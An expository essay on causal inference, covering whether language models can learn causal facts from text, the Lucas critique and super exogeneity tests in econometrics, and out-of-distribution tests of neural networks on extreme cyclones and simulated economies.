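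*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) strengthened the result for counterfactuals. In one hypothetical population, half the patients recover with or without treatment and the other half never recover. In a second, 10% recover only if treated, another 10% recover only if untreated, 40% recover regardless and 40% never do. An experiment would find a 50% recovery rate in both arms in either population, yet treatment makes no difference to anyone in the first and determines whether a fifth of patients recover in the second. Ibeling and Icard proved that, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment, no statistical test could verify any assumption strong enough to settle all such questions from experiments.

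These theorems concern the whole collection of facts at a level when no assumptions are made, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking theirs as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. If severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, the records identify the recovery rate under universal treatment as 0.65. Even with no assumption about confounders, the rate must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, because a quarter of all patients had the treatment and recovered, and half went untreated. If every relationship is linear and the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, passive data can identify even the entire model.

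### When equivalent models still agree

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information about interventions is missing from passive data. In its simplest example, a coin flip sets one variable to 0 or 1, and every other variable copies one that is already set. An observer sees either all zeros or all ones regardless of which variable copies which, so with ten variables, the data can't distinguish between a billion possible arrangements. Forcing one variable to 0 reveals which others copy it, directly or indirectly.

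In another of Emadi's constructions, with eleven variables, a learner that only observes has at most a 1 in 33 million chance of getting all the effects of interventions right, while five well-chosen interventions are enough if the learner sees the exact results of each. These are worst cases, and background knowledge can greatly shrink the gap. Almost no information is missing if the learner already knows which variables directly affect which, the noise terms are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs.

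A tester rarely needs the whole mechanism, though. In the grain market, every pair of slopes that fits the data implies that a tax of 1 would reduce sales, but by no more than 0.5. A tester who only wants to know whether the tax would reduce sales by more than 0.5 can therefore answer no, even though the data identify neither slope.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turned this into a procedure:

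1. List all the candidate models that fit the observations.
2. Choose the interventions that matter, by setting a limit on their cost.
3. Find one on which two surviving candidates disagree, and carry it out on the real system.
4. Discard the candidates that predicted wrongly, and repeat.
5. Stop when no intervention within the limit separates the survivors.

If the true model was on the list, every remaining candidate now agrees with it about every intervention within the limit, including those nobody ran. Passive data can't guarantee this. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any learner that only observes will, for some true system consistent with the data, have an expected error rate on interventions of at least half the largest disagreement between two candidates.

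The researchers demonstrated the problem on neural networks that label images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour tracked digit size. After 60,000 training examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' labels differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, exactly as often as colour-based labels did. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to.

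The guarantee depends on the list of candidates including the mechanism the network actually uses. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could still issue false certificates. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of them, so testers should keep some interventions back as a check.

### Why text is a different kind of data

In 2018, Pearl argued that any machine learning system that optimises some property of the data it observes, "however noble or sophisticated", stays at the hierarchy's level of association. Sales records, for instance, cannot show what would happen if a shop doubled its prices, since customers would react to the change. This seems to imply that language models cannot learn what causes what, because they are trained to predict text that people wrote.

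This argument confuses two kinds of data. The theorem relates observations of some variables to interventions on those same variables. A table of prices and sales contains observations of a market. An article reporting that a shop raised its prices at random and lost a tenth of its sales is an observation of text, but it describes the result of an intervention on the market. A model that learns to continue such articles can therefore pick up facts about interventions without intervening. The theorem still applies to the text itself, so predicting articles doesn't reveal what would happen if someone changed how journalists write, which is a separate question from how prices affect sales.

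Pearl came to accept this. In an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said that he had not considered that training text might contain causal information, and that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had asked ChatGPT about a prisoner whom two riflemen shoot on a captain's signal. With some prompting, it explained that the prisoner would have died even if one of them had not fired. Pearl still insisted that ChatGPT has no causal model and would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. Experiments, unlike the theorem, can settle this prediction about how models generalise.

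Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) developed the sceptical position in detail in *Causal Parrots*. They agree that text offers a "loop hole" in the theorem. For example, one can infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements taken in many places, or read it in Wikipedia. They formalise the difference with a meta SCM, a model whose observable variables contain causal facts about some other model. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, probably because wealth drives both. If a variable in the meta SCM records that wealth affects both chocolate and prizes and that neither affects the other, anyone who observes that variable knows that giving people chocolate won't win a country more prizes.

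They conjecture that language models get causal questions right *only* by reciting causal facts that appeared in the training text. They concede that proving this would require tracing where those facts came from and showing that reciting them was the best way to reduce training error, which they consider practically infeasible. So they tested how well the models of the time answered causal questions. On 20 questions about chains such as "A causes B and B causes C", GPT-3 scored 45%, and two other models scored 50% and 20%. GPT-4 scored 100%, but the researchers suspected that it had seen an earlier version of the questions.

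Low scores from early models don't show that the correct answers were recited. One of the paper's results also fits the conjecture poorly. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and no encyclopedia could have supplied those facts. A defender of the conjecture could reply that the question itself supplied them and that the model had learned the verbal pattern of chaining causes together. That may be right, but a pattern that works for any set of causes is more than a store of recited facts, and telling the two apart takes tests designed to catch memorised answers.

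Zečević and colleagues also suggest that learning from physical measurements counts as "understanding" but learning from reading does not. This seems hard to reconcile with the theorem. Measurements of altitude and temperature do not establish which affects which unless the learner adds assumptions, whereas an encyclopedia sentence can state the direction outright. People depend on such sentences too, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) observes that a trusted teacher's description can be as useful as direct experience. The better objection to learning from text is that some of it is false, and a model that only reads cannot run experiments to check it.

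Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the most direct reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their main point is that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results of a scientist's experiment are still evidence about cause and effect when someone else reads about them. Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a system could learn how to experiment by watching.

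Researchers trained a neural network to imitate an expert on artificial systems of five variables, A to E, whose connections varied from system to system. The expert first intervened on each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network choose its own actions in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, identified D's effect on E and came close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's far more closely than they matched rules based on correlations, or simpler rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

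Their test of an actual language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, is weaker evidence. The model had to work out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. It was given four worked examples covering two of the features. It then succeeded when the third decided the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features. Even so, the model could not have recited the answer, because nothing it had read stated which feature mattered in that game.

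Lampinen and colleagues provide evidence that a model can discover a mechanism when it is allowed to experiment. They don't claim that observing is as good as intervening. Their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and their learners could intervene during the test. A model that must answer from the hospital's old records can't run a trial, so knowing how to run one doesn't help it.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that models learn causal relations as linguistic associations, which are often enough to imitate human causal reasoning. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) agrees that models learn regularities of language, but adds that in scientific writing these regularities reflect real causes because the writers understood them. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes furthest and compares training to the experimental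 method. He argues that a model learns which changes in context affect what follows because its training data contains the same words in enormous numbers of slightly different contexts. However, these are differences between word sequences, and they reveal the causes of storms or recoveries only to the extent that the writers got those causes right.

Even when training data contains causal information, a model may not use it. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested this in artificial worlds where, as in the hospital, the correlation between two variables had the opposite sign to the causal effect. As the share of interventional data in training rose from zero to 100%, the models' accuracy on the direction of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, with no steady improvement.

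*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model with correct causal assumptions may still answer questions about interventions incorrectly if it has the wrong observational distribution. For example, if a language model had the correct recovery rate for every group in the hospital but put the share of severe patients at 30% instead of 50%, it would estimate the recovery rate under universal treatment at 0.75 instead of 0.65.

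## How econometricians test whether a relationship survives a change of policy

A regime is a period or setting in which the rule that sets a policy or treatment stays the same. The regime changes when, for example, a central bank starts to fight inflation harder or a hospital changes which patients it treats. The mechanism that turns the policy into an outcome should survive the change, but many correlations won't, because the old rule helped create them. Economists have used this difference as a test for about half a century, and have disagreed for much of that time about whether the test works.

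### The Lucas critique in one model

In the 1960s, American economists used large statistical models to advise the government. These models implied that higher inflation would bring faster growth and lower unemployment, but in the 1970s the country had high inflation and a deep recession at the same time. Lucas and Sargent's *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* called the predictions "wildly incorrect" and argued that none of the repairs then under way would make the models useful for choosing policy.

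Robert Lucas had published the central argument in 1976, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. Two equations are enough to derive it. Let y(t) be output and π(t) inflation, both measured from their usual levels, and let u and e be independent noise with variance 1:

- Output: y(t) = 0.5 × [π(t) − expected π(t)] + u(t)
- Policy rule: π(t) = rπ(t−1) + e(t)

Output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected, perhaps because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods. The central bank lets a fraction r of last quarter's inflation carry over into this one. People know this, so they expect inflation of rπ(t−1). Putting that into the output equation gives

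y(t) = 0.5π(t) − 0.5rπ(t−1) + u(t)

An economist can estimate this reduced form from records of output and inflation. If r is 0.8, she will find a coefficient of −0.4 on lagged inflation. If the bank then becomes stricter and r falls to 0.2, the coefficient moves to −0.1. Firms still respond to surprises exactly as before. The coefficient is closer to zero only because past inflation now predicts present inflation less well.

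The error does harm when somebody uses the old equation to choose a policy. If a policy held inflation 5 points above its usual level, people would come to expect the extra 5 points, and output would return to normal. With r at 0.8, the old equation wrongly implies that output would stay 0.5 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.5 above normal for as long as the policy lasted.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, explains that Lucas separated two effects of a new policy rule. The rule changes the path of the policy variable, which older models could handle. It also changes people's expectations, and therefore the coefficients of the equations economists fit, which those models treated as fixed.

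Lucas and Sargent accepted using reduced forms to forecast within a policy regime, which they described as "a sophisticated kind of extrapolation" that requires no understanding of the economics. But to predict the results of a new policy rule, an economist has to know which parameters will stay the same, and she can't learn that from how well a model fits past data.

### Rival theories that agree until the rule changes

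Suppose another economist believes that this quarter's inflation raises output by 0.5 per point and last quarter's lowers it by 0.4 per point, whatever anyone expected. As long as r is 0.8, his theory implies exactly the same data as the first one. Yet he would conclude that the central bank can keep output permanently high, while the first economist would conclude that it can't.

Sargent (1976), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, showed that this problem is general. Natural-rate theories hold that predictable policy cannot keep output or unemployment away from a natural level, and unnatural-rate theories hold that it can. Economists can tell these theories apart with data from two policy regimes, but not with data from only one. When r falls to 0.2, the first economist expects the coefficient on lagged inflation to become −0.1, and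 her rival expects it to stay at −0.4.

A stable coefficient, however, doesn't prove the rival right. Output may respond only to surprises, but people may form their expectations in a way that doesn't depend on the central bank's rule. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, thinks this is realistic. He argues that in an economy that shifts unpredictably, nobody can know how every piece of information bears on the future, so sensible people adopt robust forecasting rules that they don't revise whenever policy changes.

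One such rule would be to expect the same inflation as last quarter. The coefficient on lagged inflation would then be −0.5 in every regime. The fitted equation would also correctly predict the effect of holding inflation 5 points higher, since 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. An economist could therefore use it safely for that decision, even though it has no term for expectations. The regime change tests a theory of output together with a theory of how people forecast, so a failed prediction may come from an error in either.

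### The hospital changes its rule

A correlation can break down even when people's expectations play no part. When the hospital switches from treating mostly severe patients to treating mostly mild ones, a negative association becomes positive.

| | First rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mild patients treated | 20% | 80% |
| Share of severe patients treated | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery among treated patients | 0.50 | 0.80 |
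| Recovery among untreated patients | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Difference | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| Effect of the treatment | +0.10 | +0.10 |

A predictor that learned only from treatment and outcome under the first rule will now be wrong by 0.30 for both treated and untreated patients. One that also used severity will still be accurate, because recovery rates within the mild and severe groups haven't changed. It can do this without representing any mechanism, because it has the right variable. It too would fail if doctors began choosing patients by an unrecorded trait, such as frailty. Passing the test therefore shows only that a relationship holds under the kind of change that occurred.

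The training data must also exclude the new regime. A predictor trained on equal numbers of patients under the two rules would learn recovery rates of 0.65 with treatment and 0.55 without. The difference equals the true effect, but only because the two rules together happen to treat half of each group.

Under both rules, doctors treat half the patients and 60% of patients recover, so someone who tracked only the hospital's averages would not notice the change.

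### The super exogeneity test

The severity-based predictor has a property that the simpler one lacks, which econometricians call *super exogeneity*. Suppose an economist wants to know how an outcome responds to a policy variable. The variable is *weakly exogenous* if she can learn this from the equation for the outcome alone, without modelling how policymakers set the variable. It is *super exogenous* if, in addition, the parameters of that equation stay the same when policymakers change how they set the variable.

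In the hospital's records, treatment isn't weakly exogenous when the equation omits severity, because the raw difference of −0.20 isn't the treatment's effect. Once the equation includes severity, treatment is weakly exogenous, and it is super exogenous with respect to changes in how often doctors treat each group. Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, define super exogeneity only for a stated class of interventions, which here is those changes in treatment rates.

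A coefficient may measure exactly what the economist wants under the current policy but change when that policy ends.

Hendry and Santos turned the definition into a procedure that a computer can run without anyone supplying the date of a policy change:

1. Fit an equation that predicts the policy variable from past data.
2. Add an indicator for every quarter, meaning a variable that equals 1 in that quarter and 0 in all others. A regression can't include as many indicators as it has observations, so add half of them, record the ones that are statistically significant, and do the same with the other half. Then test the two retained sets together.
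3. Treat the surviving indicators as the dates on which policy departed from its usual pattern.
4. Fit the equation for the outcome, with the policy variable among its predictors, and add the surviving indicators.
5. Use an F-test, as in the Granger procedure, of whether the indicators jointly improve the fit. If they do, reject super exogeneity.

The last step works because the outcome equation already contains the actual value of the policy variable. If the shift in policy still helps to explain the outcome, the relationship depends on the regime.

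For example, let r be 0.2 and suppose the central bank raises its inflation target by 3 points and everyone knows about the change. The old equation was y(t) = 0.5π(t) − 0.1π(t−1) + u(t). For the same past inflation, people now expect inflation to be 2.4 points higher than they would have before. This lowers output by half that amount, which adds −1.2 to the equation. The indicators for quarters after the change would have coefficients of about −1.2 in the outcome equation, and with enough of these quarters the test would reject. If output depended on actual inflation instead of surprises, the indicators' true coefficients would be zero.

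Testing every quarter separately can reveal a long shift that simpler checks miss. Hendry and Santos show a series whose average jumps near the middle. A search for unusually large errors finds none, because the fitted line runs between the two levels and the whole series just looks noisy. Their procedure keeps 20 indicators that span the break.

The test needs a fairly large shift to work well. In simulations with 100 observations and a shift lasting 20 of them, the procedure kept 26% of the relevant indicators when the shift was twice the standard deviation of the noise, and 86% when it was four times as large. Missed indicators weaken the final step, so Hendry and Santos recommend a lenient threshold in the first stage, such as 2.5%. False alarms are less of a worry, because when super exogeneity was true, the test rejected it about as often as its significance level allowed in samples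 of more than 100, even if the policy variable's average or variance had shifted.

If policymakers never changed policy, there are no real shifts to include in the outcome equation, so a relationship that passes has not been tested for invariance.

### Why shifts in averages are easier to find

Hendry and Santos designed their test around jumps in a variable's average because other breaks are hard to see. In the economy where r falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while inflation continues to fluctuate around zero, an economist who keeps using the old equation will make errors of 0.3π(t−1) + u(t). The extra errors cancel out on average because inflation is above zero about as often as below it, and the typical error is only about 5% larger than before.

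After the 3-point rise in the target, by contrast, the old equation overpredicts output by an average of 1.2 every quarter. Within ten quarters, the average error would be nearly four standard errors from zero.

The Lucas critique usually concerns the first kind of break. Suppose the economist knows exactly when r changed and fits the equation separately to 40 quarters from each regime. The coefficient on lagged inflation has moved by 0.3, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so she has only a 27% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. For an 80% chance, she would need around 175 quarters, or almost 44 years, from each regime.

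Larger simulated systems behave the same way. Hendry and Santos changed every coefficient in a two-variable system for the last quarter of the sample, choosing new values that kept the long-run averages the same. They applied the Chow test, which checks whether fitting an equation separately before and after a date reduces the squared errors by more than chance would. At the 1% level, the test detected the break less than 13% of the time. When they changed only the intercepts, by five standard deviations of the noise, the test detected the change close to 100% of the time, even if it lasted a single period.

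In Hendry's earlier experiment, three of the four coefficients linking two variables to their past values reversed sign halfway through 120 observations. The tests detected this change at most 25% of the time, even though most of the responses to a shock, which economists use to advise on policy, had also reversed sign. An equation fitted to the whole sample sometimes gave the response from before the change and sometimes the one from after it.

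Hendry also concludes that a model's forecasts can fail badly without discrediting its policy implications. If a new strain of the disease lowered every patient's chance of recovery by 0.2, all the hospital's forecasts would be too high, but the treatment would still add 0.1. A model can also forecast well without capturing the mechanism. A rule that copies last quarter's value becomes accurate again almost immediately after the average jumps, and Hendry notes that simple rules like this regularly win forecasting competitions. A tester who compares accuracy after a regime change may therefore reward quick adaptation over a correct mechanism. It is safer to record in advance each model's prediction of the policy's *effect* under the new rule, and to stop the model from updating on the new data.

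### The dispute over the evidence

Lucas's argument persuaded most economists, but the early tests gave it little support. In 1992, Carlo Favero and David Hendry found that the critique did not apply to their equation for money demand in the United States. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence for the critique, and their own test on British money demand also went against it. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), concluded that the supporting evidence disappeared once studies with questionable specifications were discounted.

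These results don't show that expectations are irrelevant unless the tests would have detected an effect if there was one. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this by generating data from an artificial economy where he knew the critique applied. Policy changes had sizeable effects on behaviour in that economy, but the super exogeneity test could not detect them in samples as small as economists usually have. Researchers have since used the same simulation approach with neural networks trained on artificial economies.

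Rudebusch replied that Lindé's artificial economy reproduced real fluctuations poorly and had a central bank that steered the money supply rather than interest rates. He built another artificial economy, in which people looked ahead to varying degrees, and used estimates of how the Federal Reserve had changed its interest-rate rule. Each of his 5,000 samples had 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one. He fitted a popular model that predicts output and inflation from their past values and from interest rates, with no explicit expectations. In the typical case, a Chow test at the 5% level rejected stability in only 6% of samples, although the true coefficients had changed.

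Rudebusch attributes that result mainly to how little the coefficients moved, rather than to weak tests. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, a common measure of inflation's persistence, varied by at most 0.18 across six policy rules. In the simple model above, the coefficient on lagged inflation likewise changes little if r changes little, or if output responds only weakly to surprises. On this view the critique is correct in theory, but the changes in American policy were too modest for it to matter much. The finding depended on how strongly spending responds to interest rates, since a stronger response magnifies the effects of a new rule.

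He also records a more basic objection from Christopher Sims, that people don't treat any rule as permanent. If they already give some probability to each of several rules, they have partly allowed for an apparent change of regime, and their behaviour may hardly change.

Lubik and Surico (2006) point out in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* that the Chow test and the standard super exogeneity test wrongly assume an equation's errors are equally large before and after a policy change. A new policy can change the size of the errors as well as the coefficients. In the paper's simulation, a central bank that had responded weakly to inflation became much stricter, as the Federal Reserve did around 1980, and the typical error in the output and inflation equations fell by more than half. The larger errors in the early quarters made the change in coefficients harder to detect.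 Lubik and Surico corrected for this by giving less weight to quarters from the regime with larger errors.

The table gives the share of simulations in which each test correctly rejected super exogeneity. All the tests have a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Simulated change in policy | Output, standard test | Output, corrected | Inflation, standard test | Inflation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with 82 and 61 quarters | 2% | 11% | 9% | 46% |
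| Large, with 150 quarters in each regime | 3% | 11% | 15% | 76% |
| Milder | 6% | 11% | 21% | 23% |

Passing the standard test for output is no evidence that an equation is stable, because in samples of the usual size an equation that had changed would pass 98% of the time and one that hadn't would pass 95% of the time. Even the corrected test for inflation is fairly weak. An unstable equation would pass it 54% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of stability by less than two. With 150 quarters of data per regime, a pass would multiply those odds by about four.

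The simulations by Rudebusch and by Lubik and Surico assume different changes in policy, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Lubik and Surico's larger change, the early central bank raises interest rates by less than one point for each extra point of inflation. Expectations of inflation can then become self-fulfilling, and the economy behaves quite differently from one with a stricter bank. Rudebusch's method required a stable economy, so he raised the estimated responses to inflation in two of the early rules from 0.81 and 0.86 to 1.1. When Lubik and Surico simulated a milder change that also avoided self-fulfilling expectations, even their corrected tests usually missed it. Whether such tests could detect the actual change in policy therefore depends partly on how lax the Federal Reserve was in the 1970s.

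Lubik and Surico also tested American data from 1960 to 2005. The Chow test found no break in the equations for output and inflation. The corrected test found breaks in both, and in the equation for interest rates. Lubik and Surico estimated that the breaks occurred in 1983 for output, 1981 for inflation and 1980 for interest rates. This timing is what the Lucas critique would lead us to expect, and the breaks counter the claim that real data show no instability. They are weaker evidence that the new policy caused the instability, because other changes in the early 1980s could also have caused it.

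Including expectations in a model doesn't guarantee that it will be more stable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some forward-looking models may be less stable across policy regimes than backward-looking models that fit the data better. A modeller can call a parameter "structural" and still be wrong about what people respond to, so forward-looking models need the same stability test as backward-looking ones.

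### Predicting the effects of a new rule

Economists who advise central banks can't wait decades for a decisive test, so some limit the policies they evaluate. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, describe a standard method that treats a new path for interest rates as a series of quarterly surprises. It assumes that the public keeps believing in the old policy rule throughout. This assumption is reasonable for modest changes over short periods. When Kitagawa and Martinalli used the method to choose interest rates for the eight quarters from the start of 2006, the recommended path required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and the public would probably have stopped believing in the old rule.

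A newer method also uses the effects of announcements. In the model at the start of this section, a surprise point of inflation raises output by 0.5, and a fully expected point has no effect. An economist who had measured both effects could predict output under any new rule by splitting inflation into its expected and unexpected parts, without knowing why firms respond as they do. Research published in 2023 showed that this method works for a large class of linear models, provided that economists can estimate the effects of enough different kinds of policy news from the data. Kitagawa and Martinalli could identify only three such shocks for their eight-quarter path, so they could control what people expected at only some of the dates.

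## Testing neural networks under conditions they were not trained on

Economists have to wait for a central bank to change its rule, but researchers who train a neural network can choose which data to train it on and which to hold back for testing. They often call the result "out-of-distribution" performance, meaning performance on cases unlike the training data. The phrase covers three situations, and only one of them is the test that the Lucas critique requires.

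### Three kinds of new condition

The new cases may have more extreme values than any in training. Suppose the hospital scores severity from 0 to 10, all its past patients scored below 7, and an epidemic brings in patients who score 9. The disease works as it always did, but a network has to apply what it learned to a range where it had no training data.

The mix of cases may change instead. If the share of severe patients rises from 50% to 80%, each new patient still resembles somebody in the old records. A network whose inputs include severity can keep using the same recovery rates, but one whose only input is treatment will overestimate recovery, because the recovery rate among treated patients falls from 0.50 to about 0.43.

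The rule that sets the treatment or policy may also change, as when doctors start treating mostly mild cases. Testing a model after such a change is the Lucas test, because the change can break correlations that the old rule helped to create.

The meaning of a test result depends on which of these conditions the researcher tested. A network can have the right mechanism within its training range and still fail on extreme values, while a straight line fitted to correlations can predict those values well if the true relationship is linear. Real policy changes tend to combine all three conditions. For example, a new rule may push unemployment to a level it never reached before, and if a network then fails, the cause may be the unfamiliar level rather than the rule.

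### Withholding the strongest storms

Weather offers a fairly pure case of more extreme values, because nobody sets a policy and the physics stays the same. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps. They removed every sample from its 1979 to 2015 training data in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5. Because it also removed a quarter of the data, they trained a control network on data from which they had removed a quarter of the samples at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting weights.

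They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which pressure fell below 970 hPa. The control network forecast them about as well as a network trained on all the data. In forecasts from the network trained without strong cyclones, a weak storm intensified for about a day, then much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, this network predicted that it would weaken. All the networks scored about the same on global weather, Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and cyclone paths, so the usual measures did not reveal the problem.

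The same physics governs weak and strong tropical cyclones. A network that had learned this physics from weak storms should have forecast further strengthening. FourCastNet's failure to do so suggests that it had learned how weak storms usually behave rather than what drives them.

The network did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. It could then forecast strong storms in that region to some extent, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms it did about as well as the network trained on everything. What it learned about strong cyclones in one region therefore carried over to another. Storms outside the tropics often have pressure just as low, but they didn't help because they draw their energy from a different source. A tester therefore can't judge how new a case is from a single variable like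 pressure. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the same idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

The researchers also checked whether the forecasts reproduced a balance that holds approximately in real cyclones, between the pressure that pulls air inwards and the forces that push it outwards. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, the forecasts did not, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. So the network that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well did so without reproducing one of the main physical relationships inside them.

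Newer networks forecast cyclones much better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared several with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The best network, FGN, forecast the location more accurately for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, though it still tended to underestimate peak winds. But FGN's training didn't exclude strong cyclones, so we don't know how it would handle a storm stronger than any it had seen.

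### A transformer in a simulated economy

In a simulated economy, a researcher can change the policy rule and know exactly what should happen next. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas used such a simulation to test the Lucas critique on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a standard model of the economy in which people look ahead and firms are slow to change their prices. They then trained the transformer on data from many parameter settings and held out others to serve as new regimes.

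The transformer then forecast output, inflation and the interest rate over 50 periods under settings that were not in its training data. Its forecasts were very close to the true values, but slightly understated the size of the highest peaks and lowest troughs. A linear regression on past values, of the kind Lucas criticised, had a mean squared error about ten times as large.

Gupta and Imas also traced the effects of a single shock to demand, firms' costs or policy. The transformer generally predicted the direction and rough size of the initial effect correctly, but its later predictions swung up and down too much and sometimes changed sign. The regression greatly overstated the initial effect. They concluded that the transformer had learned something that carries over between regimes, but not the true structure of the economy.

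The correct signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because in a model like this they are mostly the same whatever the parameters. A predictor that had learned only the usual direction of each response would also get them right in a new regime. The false oscillations are more informative, because the path after the shock depends on how the parts of the economy interact.

A more serious objection is that the transformer received the model's parameters and the shocks as inputs. The economics blogger whymacro points out in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* that a New Keynesian economy is a function of only these two things. The transformer was therefore learning to reproduce a formula from all its inputs, whereas a real economist sees only the outcomes. The comparison with the regression was also unequal, because the regression didn't have this information. The test settings came from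 the same distribution as the training settings. When Apoorva Lal reran the exercise with parameters further outside the training range, both the forecasts and the responses to shocks got worse.

In response, Gupta and Imas trained a transformer that saw only past outcomes and compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy observations. The transformer's error was substantially lower. The new design addresses the complaint about inputs, but whymacro found the result unsurprising because the filter had only a single sequence of data to learn from. The simulated data came from a vector autoregression whose coefficients drift over time. Nobody in such a system responds to a policy rule, so the experiment can't serve as a Lucas test.

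A network could also pass the original test without understanding expectations. In the two-equation economy used earlier to derive the Lucas critique, the coefficient on past inflation is −0.5r, where r is the fraction of inflation that the central bank lets carry over. A network trained on r = 0.2 and r = 0.8 could learn coefficients of −0.1 and −0.4, then average them to get the correct coefficient of −0.25 for a new regime with r = 0.5.

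A rule change that the bank keeps secret would distinguish a network that grasps the mechanism from one that has merely matched coefficients to rules. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the public doesn't know, people keep forming expectations in the old way, so the coefficient stays at −0.4 until they notice. A network that has merely matched coefficients to rules would predict −0.1. For the test to be fair, the researcher has to tell the network that the change is secret.

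### Training on many regimes

In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) ran a larger version of this kind of experiment. The New Keynesian model belongs to the family of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the path of an economy from the decisions of forward-looking households and firms. Xu's benchmark, DSGE-Gym, turns such models into test environments. Xu reports results for eight of them, although the paper's list of contributions gives the number as ten, and the code includes three more. The smallest have 11 variables, and the largest, the European Central Bank's New Area-Wide Model, has 230.

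Each network predicts next quarter's variables from this quarter's variables and next quarter's shocks. Xu supplies those shocks, so here too the networks receive information that no real forecaster has. In an economy where the government changes its spending, the trained models' errors under familiar conditions ("on-path") were between 0.004 and 0.08 times each variable's usual standard deviation.

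With shocks five times the usual size, the transformer's error rose to 3.8, while a linear regression's was 0.25. Xu also tried a simplified version of the true economic model that is accurate near the economy's normal state. Its error was 0.80, higher than a small neural network's 0.37. A model can therefore have roughly the right mechanism for ordinary conditions and still do badly on extreme values.

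To test how neural networks handle a changed policy rule, Xu compared two kinds of training with the same amount of data. Narrow training used a single rule and ordinary shocks, while wide training used simulated data from a range of rules and larger shocks. The table shows the errors under a new rule in six of the economies.

| What the new rule changes | Linear, narrow | Linear, wide | Transformer, narrow | Transformer, wide |
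|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Carbon tax | 6.69 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Response to inflation | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Response to exchange rate | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

According to Xu's abstract, wide training cuts the error under a new rule by a factor of 10 to 280 when the rule moves the economy into new conditions. The firm-entry economy, which the paper adds later, raises the maximum to about 670. Both maximums are for the linear regression. The transformer's largest improvement in the table is about 50-fold, and it doesn't improve in the last row.

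The errors from narrow training depend mostly on how far the new rule moves the economy from the training data. Cheaper entry raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units, far outside the narrow data. A central bank that responds more strongly to inflation keeps the economy closer to its normal state, and the errors are small even with narrow training. Much of the apparent failure on a Lucas test therefore comes from values the network did not see in training.

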